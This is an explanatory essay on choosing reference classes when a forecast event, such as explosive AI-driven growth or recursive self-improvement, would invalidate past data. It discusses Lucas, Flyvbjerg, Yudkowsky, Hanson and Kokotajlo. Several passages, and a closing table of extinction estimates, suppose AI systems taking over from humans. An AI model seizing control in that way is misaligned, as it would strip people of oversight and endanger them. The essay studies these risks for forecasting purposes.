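# Choosing reference classes when the forecast event would destroy its own base rates

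## What a base rate is and how an event can make it useless

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a set of past cases, called the reference class. Insurers price a policy from the accident records of similar drivers, and a transport ministry can estimate what a railway will cost from what earlier railways cost. The forecaster has to choose the reference class, because past cases can be grouped in more than one way. Forecasting from a base rate assumes that the next case will arise under much the same conditions as the earlier ones. That assumption fails for events that would end the conditions that produced the record.

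Economic growth is a clear example. No rich country has sustained growth of 10% a year or more for decades. The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years, according to Davidson (2021) in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. He asks whether advanced AI could cause explosive growth of 30% a year, which would double world output every two or three years. Many economists doubt it, according to the introduction to *The Great Inflection?*, a debate between Clancy and Besiroglu. One obvious reason for doubt is that growth has never been that fast in more than a century of data. But those data come from economies that ran on human labour, so they may not be evidence against AI causing such growth.

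*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) makes the case for the second reading. One simple model in the paper sets output at Y = A·L^α·K^(1−α), where L is labour, K is capital such as machines and buildings, A is the level of technology, and α, the weight on labour, is about 0.7. Investors can double the machines but not the workers, and doubling the machines alone multiplies output by 2^0.3, a gain of about 23%. Each round of investment therefore adds less output than the one before. Better technology can offset this, but new ideas also come from people, and on the theory of growth that Erdil and Besiroglu favour, long-run growth should stay close to the growth rate of the population, at most around 3% a year. If an AI system could do a worker's job, firms could use their revenue to buy more labour as well as more machines. Doubling both L and K doubles output, which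 helps to pay for the next doubling.

If that is right, the record of 3% growth would look the same whether or not AI could one day produce 30%, so it cannot settle the question. The record still carries some weight, because regulation and shortages of land and energy have held back growth in the past and would not disappear as soon as AI could do every job. Erdil and Besiroglu count these constraints among the more serious reasons for doubt. They also warn that their forecast uses economic models outside the range in which anyone has tested them.

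Forecasting 3% growth because growth has usually been 3% is an outside view, which relies on the statistics of similar cases and leaves out the details of this one. The argument about buying labour is an inside view, which reasons from the causes and details of the case itself. A regime is a period in which the same underlying process generates the data, such as the long period in which economies have needed human workers for most tasks. A break, called a structural break in statistics, is a lasting change in that process that makes earlier data misleading. A recession is not normally a break, because growth dips and then returns to its old pattern.

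People now also use "outside view" more loosely. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, collected uses that ranged from extending a trend line to deferring to experts to feeling that an idea sounds like science fiction. He objected that these habits borrow the good reputation that reference classes have earned, and he wanted people to drop the phrase altogether.

### Why forecasters trust the outside view

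In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1977) distinguished what a forecaster knows about the particular case from what is known about outcomes in similar cases, which they called distributional or base-rate data. They argued that people neglect base-rate data even when they have it. For example, scientists and writers underestimate how long a project will take despite long experience of missing their own deadlines, a tendency Kahneman and Tversky named the planning fallacy.

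Part of their explanation is simple probability. A building is finished on time only if nothing delays it, and many things can. Suppose there are ten independent hazards, each with a 5% chance of causing a delay. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, though a planner who considered them one by one would dismiss each of them. Asking how long such projects usually take avoids this problem, because the usual duration already includes unforeseen delays.

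*Beware the 'inside view'* describes a team Kahneman assembled in the 1970s to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year of work, he asked each member to write down how long the draft would take, and the answers clustered around two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years, and he rated the present team slightly below average. Fox knew this base rate but had not thought to use it, and his own written guess had been as optimistic as everyone else's. The team carried on and took eight years to finish the textbook, which nobody ever used. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the outside view in this case "surely a fluke" and does not offer the story as proof. He and the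 management scholar Dan Lovallo made the general case in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), which traces over-optimistic forecasts to a strong tendency to treat each problem as unique and to anchor on plans and scenarios.

Experiments on everyday deadlines are better evidence. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses two of them in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). Japanese students expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline and finished 1 day before it. Asked when they had finished similar work in the past, they said 1 day before the deadline. In the other experiment, people who described exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who gave only a date expected to finish 4 days before. Both groups finished about 3 days before, so the detailed plans made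 the forecasts worse.

Yudkowsky accepts the lesson for essays and shopping because a new essay resembles the old ones about as closely as they resemble each other, and much the same forces are at work each time. He compares writing another essay to drawing one more ball from a barrel after many draws have shown what the barrel contains. He objects to people who cite that result as authority in cases such as self-improving AI, where there are no earlier cases to draw on.

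Large construction projects fit his condition fairly well. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into a formal procedure for them, reference class forecasting, which he sets out in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg 2006). The forecaster picks a class of past projects that is broad enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough to be comparable, works out the distribution of outcomes in that class, and then places the new project within the distribution. Cost overruns in Flyvbjerg's data averaged 44.7% for rail projects and 20.4% for roads. From the full distributions (172 completed projects, in the case of roads) he calculated "uplifts", percentages to add to a promoter's estimate. A funder of a rail scheme who accepts a 50% chance of going over budget should add 40%, and one who accepts only a 20% chance should add 57%.

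In 2004 the engineering firm Ove Arup applied the rail uplifts to a proposed second tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Arup calculated that the project would need a budget of £357 million for an even chance of staying within it, and £400 million for an 80% chance. Arup thought even those figures were probably low, because the government meant its uplifts for a later stage of planning than the tram had reached.

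The tram calculation compares two forecasts, so it illustrates the method but does not test it. The overruns themselves provide stronger support. Flyvbjerg found that cost forecasts had not become more accurate over the 70 years for which he had data. Such a steady bias makes past overruns a good guide to the next one, and it also suggests that no break had occurred. By 2016 forecasters had used the method in the UK, the Netherlands, Hong Kong, Denmark and Switzerland, among other places, according to *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016*.

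Much of the method's value comes from its strictness about exceptions. Flyvbjerg allows managers a smaller uplift only if they have evidence that they estimate costs significantly better than their predecessors did, and the *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) warns that adjustments made without objective evidence may let optimism back in. This strictness is sensible because people planning a project can nearly always find a reason to expect theirs to go better. But it becomes a handicap when the case really is different and there will be no objective evidence of the difference until afterwards.

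The same weakness shows up in the arithmetic. Kahneman and Tversky proposed a formula for how far to move from an intuitive guess toward the average of the class:

estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive guess − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between such forecasts and actual outcomes. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, a publisher's expert expects a book to sell 12,000 copies in a category that averages 4,000. If the expert could pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time, ρ is roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and the corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800. Kahneman and Tversky anticipated the objection that corrected forecasts will rarely predict anything outside past experience. They answered that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly labelling many ordinary ones exceptional.

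The formula works well as long as the class average stays the same. If an event changes that average, the formula pulls every estimate toward a number that no longer applies. The pull is strongest when ρ is low, which is when the forecaster has the least confidence in the inside view. Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view may miss outcomes beyond all historical precedent, though he thinks it will be more accurate than the inside view for most projects.

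### One case, many classes

Philosophers have known since the nineteenth century that even a careful forecaster cannot simply find the reference class. In *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866, John Venn observed that any individual belongs to an indefinite number of classes. He imagined that nine out of ten Englishmen suffer from living in Madeira and that nine out of ten people with consumption benefit from it, and asked what advice to give an Englishman with consumption. Both frequencies can be correct, but they support opposite advice.

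Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For Venn's patient, that would be consumptive Englishmen in Madeira, if there were statistics on them. If there are none, two classes remain, neither of which contains the other, and the rule does not choose between them. Narrowing without limit does not help either, because the class eventually contains only the case whose outcome is in question. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that versions of this problem affect rival interpretations of probability as well as the frequency interpretation.

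Forecasters often have to choose between a reference class with more data and one that more closely resembles their case. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, a publisher forecasting a new book's sales could compare it with the author's other books, with books on the same topic, or with hard-cover novels in general. Hard-cover novels provide the most data but resemble the book least. The author's other books resemble it most, but the new one may well sell outside their range. Kahneman and Tversky thought books on the same topic might be the best choice in this example, but that is not a general rule. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can keep the problem small across thousands of predictions made together, but concedes that they cannot solve it for an individual case. Explosive growth is an individual case, so these tools would not solve the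 problem for someone forecasting it.

Growth data can be split into different reference classes in the way Venn described. Davidson notes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for 150 years, while growth in world output has accelerated over the past 10,000. Someone who uses the past 150 years as the reference class will expect steady growth to continue, while someone who uses the past 10,000 will think further acceleration fairly natural. Yudkowsky uses the term "reference class tennis" for the dispute that usually follows, in which each side argues from its own preferred class.

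### Difficulties that look alike

Forecasters of unusual events often confuse three problems: the event has never occurred, the event would change the process that produces the data, and the event would remove the people who keep the record. Each can arise without the others and needs a different remedy.

If a river gauge has a hundred years of readings, none above eight metres, a nine-metre flood would be unprecedented, but engineers can still estimate its chance from the smaller floods because the rain and the river have not changed. Other cases are harder. In 1977, Kahneman and Tversky described the date of an effective cure for leukaemia and the demand for nuclear energy in 2000 as "essentially unique" problems, where an expert had to work from the particulars alone. They suggested getting round some problems of this kind by changing the quantity. The costs of developing two unrelated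 new products are hard to compare, but the percentages by which they exceed their budgets may be comparable. A lack of precedent does not make the outside view more appropriate. Kokotajlo quotes someone who argued that because nobody has seen an AGI takeoff (a rapid rise of AI to and beyond human ability), any attempt to understand one must rely on outside-view considerations. Kokotajlo thought this exactly backwards, since the outside view would work far better if there had been many takeoffs to count.

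An event can also have many precedents and still make other past data unreliable. Governments have abandoned fixed exchange rates many times, so that event has a usable base rate. But ten calm years under a fixed rate are a poor guide to how the currency will move in the year after the government abandons it. Kahneman and Tversky described the same problem in experts who forecast a firm's revenue on the unstated assumption of normal conditions, and who say that in a war or a depression "all bets are off". Such forecasts cover only part of the uncertainty, so surprises come more often than the experts expect. The economist Robert Lucas made a related argument about economic policy in 1976, now known as the Lucas critique.

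An event can also destroy the records of it, or the people who keep them. If a town keeps its only fire register in a wooden town hall, the register will never include the fire that burns the hall down. Human extinction is the extreme case, because someone has to be alive to check whether it has happened. Anyone who checks will find that it hasn't, whether the yearly chance has been one in a million or one in a thousand. The fact that we have not gone extinct is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a record with no floods, though philosophers disagree about how much weaker.

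Explosive growth has no precedent and would change the process that produces the data, but it need not remove the people who keep the records. Erdil and Besiroglu define it by the output that statistical agencies would measure in conditions at least as good as today's, so the agencies have to survive for growth to count as explosive. A takeover by AI systems could involve all three difficulties, since it could also remove the record-keepers.

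A forecaster facing such an event does best to start with causes, asking which past data the event would invalidate and which would still apply. Choosing among rival reference classes comes next, because a class drawn wholly from the regime that is about to end may be of little use. If nothing like the event has ever happened, the forecaster needs a way to assign a probability to something with a count of zero, and the frequency of past breaks can help. The history of energy, population and macroeconomic forecasting then shows how well people who expected breaks, and people who ignored them, have done. Only after that is it worth combining a forecast in which the old pattern holds with one in which it ends, first for explosive growth and then for automated AI research, in which AI systems would do all or nearly all the work of improving AI.

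## Finding which past data the event would invalidate

An event that ends a regime rarely invalidates all the data from it. If AI systems learned to do most human jobs, the past century of growth rates might become a poor guide within a few years, but data on how long concrete takes to set would still hold. A forecaster therefore has to ask of each data series what produced the numbers, whether the event would change that cause, and in which direction the numbers would then move. Knowing the direction is useful even when the size of the change is unknown, because a figure known to be too low is still a lower bound.

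### Lucas on inflation and unemployment

Economists noticed long ago that prices and wages rise faster in booms than in slumps. From the 1950s, large statistical models of the economy included this pattern as an equation, the Phillips curve. Simulations on those models implied that a government could have permanently lower unemployment if it accepted permanently higher inflation. In 1976 Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that the simulations could not support this conclusion, however well the equations fitted the past.

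His example has many suppliers selling the same good in separate markets. Suppliers see the price in their own market at once but have to guess the general price level. When their price rises, they cannot tell whether local demand has gone up, which is a reason to produce more, or whether all prices have gone up, which is not. They assume some of each and produce a little more. Across all the markets this gives

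output = normal output + s × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

where s is the strength of the suppliers' response. Suppose, for illustration, that inflation has averaged 2% for decades, that everyone expects 2%, and that s is 0.5. In a year of 4% inflation output will be 1% above normal, and an economist who plots many such years will find a steady trade-off. Now suppose the government aims for 4% every year. Once suppliers expect 4%, the bracket is zero and output returns to normal. If inflation also becomes more erratic, suppliers will blame it for more of any price rise they see, and s will shrink.

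The Lucas critique generalises this. The equations in an economic model summarise decisions that people make in light of the conditions they expect, so a policy change that alters those conditions also alters the equations. A model's good forecasting record under the old policy therefore doesn't show that it will forecast well under the new one. Lucas observed that Phillips curves had roughly predicted the first phase of the inflation of his day but missed the "adverse" shift in the curve that followed. Economists dispute how often the critique matters in practice.

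Lucas mostly exempted short-term forecasting from his critique. Forecasters were already adjusting their equations when recent errors ran in one direction, and they largely ignored data from before 1947. These habits made little sense if the underlying relationships were fixed, and Lucas thought they helped explain the forecasters' success. The same data could be useful for forecasting the next quarter but misleading about the effects of a policy the government had never tried.

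In another of Lucas's examples, the old estimate is known to be too low, so it is still usable as a minimum. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how much an investment tax credit, which lets firms deduct part of the cost of new equipment from their tax bills, adds to the equipment firms want to own. They treated the credit as permanent. But governments often offer such credits temporarily to make firms bring purchases forward, and a firm that expects the credit to vanish has a stronger reason to buy now. Using Hall and Jorgenson's own figures for the cost of capital and depreciation, Lucas calculated that the effect could be about seven times as large for a credit that constantly comes and goes, and about 4.5 times as large for one that is off for five years on average and then on for one year. He expected somewhat smaller ratios in a model with realistic delays.

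Lucas could calculate the size of the correction because he assumed that firms knew the rule that determined when the credit was in force. He thought it difficult, perhaps impossible, to work out how firms had interpreted the actual credit of 1962, because the policy was new. When an event has no precedent, a forecaster should expect to learn more about the direction of the error than about its size.

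### Moore's law with computers as the engineers

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, applies the same reasoning to computer chips. He states Moore's law as a doubling of chip speeds every 18 months. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had charted this trend out to the point where a $1,000 computer would have a billion times the power of a human brain. Yudkowsky asked him whether the trend should keep the same slope once such minds existed. Kurzweil answered, off the cuff, that machine superintelligence would be what kept the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this got the causes backwards, because chips improve through the work of engineers, and engineers who think faster should improve them faster.

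A naive calculation shows how much faster. Suppose the researchers are programs running on the chips they design. The first doubling takes 18 months. The researchers then think twice as fast, so their next 18 months of thinking take 9 months by the calendar, and the 18 after that take 4.5. The total is

18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months

The tenth doubling would bring the total gain to about a thousandfold roughly a day before the end of the 36th month, when the formula reaches infinite speed.

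The same idea can be written as a differential equation. Let y be the research done so far, counted in the researchers' own time, and choose units so that chip speed is e^y, which is Moore's law restated. Researchers who run on the chips accumulate their own time at the speed of the chips, so

y′ = e^y

Rearranging gives e^(−y) dy = dt, and integrating gives e^(−y) = c − t, where the starting conditions fix the constant c. Hence

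y = −log(c − t), and chip speed = 1/(c − t)

Speed grows hyperbolically, meaning its growth rate rises as speed increases and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date, when t = c.

If chips initially improve at a rate that would double their speed in 18 months, c is 18/ln 2, or about 26 months, rather than 36. The two forecasts differ by about ten months only because researchers move to faster chips continuously in the equation and once per doubling in the sum.

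Other assumptions matter more. The roboticist Hans Moravec had published the equation earlier, but in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999) he called its central assumption "surely too optimistic". The equation assumes that each addition to knowledge multiplies chip speed by a constant factor, whereas new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. He tried weaker assumptions, with W standing for knowledge. Speed still reaches infinity in finite time if it rises only as e^√W, or as W². If speed is simply proportional to W, growth is exponential and never reaches infinity. Moravec did not settle where between W and W² the change comes, but any power of W greater than the first is enough for speed to reach infinity.

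A physical bottleneck removes the infinity. Suppose 6 of the original 18 months are spent building the factory, which faster thinking cannot speed up. The doublings then take 18, 12, 9 and 7.5 months and settle toward 6, so progress levels off at three times its original speed. Yudkowsky notes that high-energy physicists wait for accelerators and astronomers for telescope time, while theoretical mathematicians are limited only by their own thinking. He takes the fact that most laboratories close at night as a sign that thinking is what limits progress in most fields. By 2013 he no longer expected Moore's law to play much part in a rapid rise of AI, partly because new chip factories are slow to build and an AI could sooner improve its own algorithms or spread to more of the existing hardware.

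So the date moves from 26 months to 36 to never as the assumptions change, but in every version chips improve faster than they would with a fixed team of human engineers. Yudkowsky trusts the direction of the change for this sort of reason. He doubts that the real curve would be even roughly hyperbolic, but he expects the new trend to stay well above the old one. In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky (2008) was likewise willing to say "Things should speed up here" but not that the doubling time should halve. He would calculate a moon rocket's path from physics and take the outside view of an ordinary project. Where the causes themselves change, he would reason from causes, but draw only loose conclusions with lopsided support.

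### The objection that nobody can see the causes

Yudkowsky raises an objection to his own argument. Anyone can count the transistors on a chip each year, but nobody has measured the "difficulty" of designing chips or the "knowledge" of their designers. A forecaster who is free to invent such quantities can choose curves for them that lead to any conclusion, so it would be safer to extend the observed trend. The economist Robin Hanson had made a similar complaint in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. Hanson wanted people to test new concepts on familiar cases before relying on them for remote ones, and he thought Yudkowsky relied on concepts of his own.

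Nerve signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, so it should be physically possible to think about a million times faster than people do. Researchers at that speed would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. Yudkowsky asks whether they would still need 18 months to produce the next generation of chips. If they would need less time, the trend depends on how fast the engineers think, and the remaining question is how much. Extending the old trend also relies on something unobserved, because it assumes that chips will become harder to design at exactly the rate at which the designers become faster.

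He adds that history limits which curves a forecaster can choose. If the difficulty of designing chips rose fast enough to cancel the gain from faster researchers, human engineers should have made slower-than-exponential progress, and they did not. The difficulty could jump just as AI takes over the research, but that would be an odd coincidence. Later in the paper he suggests that each side write down its assumed curves, discard those that contradict the record, and see what the rest predict.

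The argument from history is weaker than the argument from the extreme case, because the human effort was not constant. Yudkowsky notes that Intel put exponentially more researcher-hours and money into successive generations of chips. Exponentially growing effort could produce exponential progress even if speed were only proportional to accumulated research, the version in which Moravec found no infinity. Yudkowsky's partial reply is that computing power doubled in less time than Intel's investment did. On that crude measure, speed rises as a power of research greater than one, which would be enough for runaway growth if there were no bottlenecks. The derivation also simplifies the trend by assuming a constant doubling time of 18 months. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* found that doubling times had been shrinking in all six of the technology trends it examined.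 Progress is still likely to speed up as long as AI researchers add to the human effort, but an explosion requires much more than that.

Researchers have begun to measure some of the missing quantities. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems' judgment about experiments with that of human experts. It calculates that progress would sustain itself in a laboratory where AI directs every experiment if the return to researcher quality exceeded about 0.21, though it describes its extrapolations as naive. A forecaster of this event would need to know the return to research away from steady growth, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) still lists as something to measure.

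Yudkowsky concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data and that it is easy to make mistakes about curves nobody can observe directly. He does not think this makes reference class forecasting a good solution, because for AI it ends in "reference class tennis", where each side argues for its own reference class.

### Five series put to the test

The table takes the event to be AI systems that can do nearly all human work, including research.

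| Series | What produced it | Would the event change the cause? | What it is still good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth since 1870 | Investment, and ideas from a limited supply of human workers and researchers | Yes. Firms could buy more labour and more research, so growth should rise | A lower bound, if institutions keep working |
| Time taken to adopt new technologies | Learning, reorganisation, replacement of old equipment, official approval | Partly. AI could shorten the learning and redesign, but not necessarily the approval | An upper bound on the time, and close to an estimate where regulators set the pace |
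| Time taken to build power plants | Permits, site work, manufacture of large parts, grid connections | Little at first. More once robots do the building | An estimate for the early years, with a wider range |
| Frequency of past breaks | Discoveries, wars, policy changes and the number of people looking for something new | Not before the event happens | An estimate of how often regimes end, which says little about what follows |
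| Accuracy of people who predicted breaks | Human judgment, incentives and the theories available | No. They made their forecasts under the old regime | A discount to apply to predictions of a break, including one's own |

Forecasts based on past growth could be too high or too low, depending on the event. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) cites an estimate that research productivity is halving about every 13 years. If that is right, steady progress requires research effort to double every 13 years, which means growing more than 5% a year. If the supply of human researchers stopped growing and AI did not replace them, growth would slow and the forecasts would be too high. If AI systems did the research, the forecasts would be too low. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to substitute for human researchers would bring a century of technological progress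 in a decade. If AI does take over research, the historical record supports expecting faster progress, but the factor of ten has to come from a model.

Trends in AI can also bend either way. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) deals with the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes half the time. It attributes the growth in time horizons to growth in compute, the computing power available to developers, and rescales the trend accordingly:

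future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

If compute grew half as fast as before, the time horizon would too, and the old trend would be an upper bound. If AI systems took over the research that improves AI, the old trend could be a lower bound. The paper estimates the ratio between the two growth rates from OpenAI's data alone, and a single company's data cannot show whether that ratio would stay fixed after such a change.

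A data series works as a bound only if the event's effects all push it the same way. AI workers would raise growth, but a war over AI or a ban on using it could lower growth, so past growth is a floor only for a world in which AI is widely used and the economy still functions. Power plant construction times are harder to use. AI could speed up design and paperwork, while a rush of orders for new data centres could lengthen the queue for turbines. Past construction times are therefore neither a floor nor a ceiling, and the forecaster can only widen the range around them.

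A forecaster who has discarded past growth rates as an estimate can still get a rough ceiling on growth in the early years from construction times, which the event would not invalidate. Suppose a power plant takes four years to build. Most of the electricity available two years from now will come from plants that already exist or are under construction, whatever AI does in the meantime. Output that depends on new electricity could not double every few months during those two years unless firms found ways to use much less power per unit.

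Some conclusions hardly depend on past data. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) applies the Lucas critique to its own model, whose parameters come from the world before the change. The paper treats results close to accounting, such as which kinds of tax would reach the profits from AI, as robust, and results that rest on fitted numbers as fragile. It recommends relying on the ranking of the policies and reporting the numbers as ranges.

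The data in the last two rows of the table would still be valid after the event, because an event cannot change what happened before it. A forecaster can use the frequency of past breaks to judge whether a break is coming, but then needs causal reasoning to judge what the world would be like afterwards. The past frequency may underestimate the chance of a break if far more people are now looking for the next breakthrough. The accuracy row is relevant to arguments like Yudkowsky's. In 2008 he wondered how causal reasoning had done against trend extrapolation when the two conflicted, and could not think of a historical example, but there are several in energy and population forecasting.

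## Choosing between rival reference classes

After working out which data would survive the event, a forecaster will often still have several reference classes left, and these can lead to very different forecasts. Between 2008 and 2010, a group of bloggers disagreed in this way about whether to expect an intelligence explosion, in which an AI system repeatedly improves its own design and soon far exceeds human ability.

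In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), Hanson complained that nearly everyone writing on the subject took an inside view and imagined the event in detail. He looked instead at the few past switches to a faster mode of growth, which he counted as the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. On that record another switch was perhaps overdue, and the economy might then double within weeks. He also thought that the pioneers of each new mode had gained less of an advantage than those before them, so he expected only moderate inequality next time, and nothing like an AI in a basement taking over the world.

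A blogger called taw classed belief in an intelligence explosion with beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and gave that class a success rate of 0%. Yudkowsky replied in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* that if he had to pick a reference class, he would put self-improving AI with the origin of life and the arrival of human design alongside evolution. Judged by that class, he argued, anyone who expects things to go on much as before will end up looking "pathetically overconservative".

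He did not think his class settled anything either. If a single AI took off, people would say afterwards that it had resembled the origin of life. If the whole economy sped up, they would say it had resembled farming, and if nothing happened, they would compare it to the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel. Each player had found a real similarity, but the method gave them no way to tell which one mattered.

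### When to stop listening to arguments

Yudkowsky objected most to the idea that a reference class should end the discussion. He accepts that it can when there are many past cases much like the new one, as with homework. In his example, a student plans to finish an assignment 8 days early. The student planned to finish the last three assignments 10, 9 and 10 days early but finished them 1, 1 and 2 days early, so the forecast is 1 day early. The forecaster can ignore the student's protest that this time is different, because detailed plans did not improve the forecasts in the Christmas shopping experiment.

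The homework data show both how students perform and how little their reasons help them predict it. Hanson had four cases of how growth changes, but no data on how much reasoning about causes helps to forecast such changes. Nobody has a set of past growth transitions in which people who reasoned about the causes forecast worse than people who counted earlier transitions.

Hanson thought the criticism unfair because he had spent much time answering Yudkowsky's arguments. In the comments, he described inside and outside views as lying on a continuum. He said outside views mostly use surface features that many people have found useful, while inside views use concepts about underlying processes and longer chains of inference. On this account, the important question is how well grounded the concepts are. He asked Yudkowsky what "intelligence" and "self-improving" leave out, why those omissions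 were reasonable here, and how other people who relied on those concepts had fared.

He had also predicted that people would plead for an exception, as they did when the old rules supposedly did not apply to the dotcom economy. Later evidence supports his suspicion. In *Uniqueness Bias* (2024), Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues studied the tendency of planners and managers to see their decisions as one of a kind. Their article *The Uniqueness Trap* (2025) covers more than 1,300 IT projects. Managers' views of how unusual their projects were did not correlate with how unusual the projects really were, but the projects they thought unusual did markedly worse. The researchers found a precedent in the same organisation or industry for each of the 59 projects that managers had rated most unusual.

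A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay added that the psychologist Philip Tetlock had found that simple statistical models generally beat experts on politics, a much messier subject than homework. Yudkowsky was not surprised that the experts did badly, because he thought they had dreadful incentives, but he asked whether anyone had built the models before the events. IT projects and political contests also recur within a regime. The evidence therefore shows that people often mistake ordinary cases for exceptions, but not how often they are right to treat an event that would end the regime as an exception.

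Hanson's own class is also small, with four members spread over some 600 million years. His forecast of moderate inequality relies on causal explanations, for example that people have become better at sharing information and so have less need to displace each other, which makes the forecast partly an inside view. One reader replied with a different causal argument, that rivals could easily copy farming and industry, but a company can keep an AI's code on its own servers.

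taw's class is weaker still, because it counts beliefs and not events. Farming and industry did bring new worlds, and they are missing from the class because nobody remembers them as prophecies. It does support one modest conclusion, that confidence and a vivid story are poor evidence that the world is about to change.

Reasoning from causes works best where people understand the causes well. Muehlhauser (2013), in *Model Combination and Adjustment*, gives the example of single-processor speed. This speed had risen for decades through several kinds of hardware, so an outside view implied that it would keep rising. An inside view based on energy use and heat implied trouble around 2005, and the trend broke in 2004. But a researcher who later reviewed the semiconductor industry's roadmaps found nobody who had predicted that the main technical problems would stop the trend, even though the roadmaps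 had identified those problems well in advance and dated them accurately. Editions from 2001 to 2005 still listed highly overoptimistic speeds, though as targets rather than forecasts.

Yudkowsky had far less evidence about self-improving AI than chip engineers had about transistors, so he made loose predictions, which are hard to prove wrong. The same problem affects newer disputes. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years and become capable enough to make other people's calculations of what it cannot do "moot". That may be right, but an argument that dismisses every contrary calculation this way depends entirely on the evidence for the loop.

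Yudkowsky's condition seems right for deciding when to stop listening to arguments, but too strict for deciding whether to look at past cases at all, since even four loosely similar cases can provide a starting point. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that most methods for forecasting human-level AI use inside-view reasoning and that such models may share errors, so even a rough estimate from an independent source is a useful check.

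### One name for several methods

People call both Hanson's four transitions and Flyvbjerg's 172 road projects outside views. Kokotajlo's *Taboo “Outside View”*, which asked people to drop the phrase, lists other ways they use it, such as to mean averaging several methods or correcting for a suspected bias. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. His list of inside views includes causal models, vivid imagining, expertise, and deferring to a few trusted people. One well-known model of when advanced AI will arrive is on both lists.

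The studies of deadlines and construction costs support counting outcomes in a large class of close cases. They do not support someone who moves their own date for AI back by a few years because they think their friends expect it too soon. That person has corrected for a bias, but has guessed the size of the correction and ignored biases in the other direction. Kokotajlo suggests calling a comparison an analogy when it has few cases and weaker similarities. By that standard, Hanson's and Yudkowsky's classes are analogies. The class taw uses has many members, but they are only loosely similar to the case being forecast.

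A reviewer of the post thought Kokotajlo went too far, since people also misuse "truth" and "capitalism", and it would be enough to ask what someone means by "outside view". Kokotajlo called this milder version sensible but stood by his own. Another reader kept "inside view" and "outside view" to distinguish looking at mechanisms from looking at patterns, without implying that either is better. Muehlhauser suggests an easier change, which is to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view" as a reminder that there are others.

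Forecasting advice still commonly refers to "the" reference class, as if there were only one. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains AI systems to forecast events, instructs them to establish the base rate for "the relevant reference class" before looking at the specifics. This is sound advice when one class is obvious. For an event that would end a regime, choosing the class is the hard part, and the forecaster has to do it before following the instruction.

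Choosing even a well-populated class depends on a theory of what matters. Manheim (2020), in *Multitudinous outside views*, asks how long Kim Jong-un will live. Life expectancy for North Korean men is 68. Kim's father lived to 70 and his grandfather to 82, but his brother died at 46. A political scientist might prefer the class of dictators of small nuclear powers who know what happened to Gaddafi after he gave up his weapons programme, a class with no other members. Demographers and political scientists choose different classes because they have different models of what kills dictators.

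A good model can also make the choice of reference class less important. Tesla's share price was $1,800 when Manheim wrote, and for 90% of the previous year it had been between $200 and $1,000, so its own past prices were useless as a reference class. But if prices move in random steps, the forecaster needs a base rate for the size of the steps, and several groups of similar shares will give roughly the same figure. In a forecasting tournament, Manheim took the distribution from option prices, and he reports doing far better than forecasters who had built models from past prices.

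### How far the answers can spread

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects reference classes for the effects of superhuman AI. Freitas-Groff calls the work a rough starting point. The table gives his estimates of the chance that such an AI causes human extinction within fifty years.

| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
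| Species lost to a newly capable species | 0 | 67% | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Past inventions that seemed threatening | 0.61% | 6.33% | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Serious defects in consumer products | almost 0 | 58.5% | 2.29% | 0.0645% |
| Disasters caused by AI systems so far | 0 | 0.104% | 0.0718% | 0.139% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0 | 0.056% | 0.00539% | 0.000365% |

The arithmetic means in the first and last rows differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Some of the numbers are doubtful. In the row for AI systems so far, the geometric mean is higher than the highest estimate, which is impossible for an average, so the row contains at least one mistake. The two means for species differ by a factor of about thirteen in the table, but elsewhere in the document they appear as 8.24% and 0.907%, which differ by a factor of about nine.

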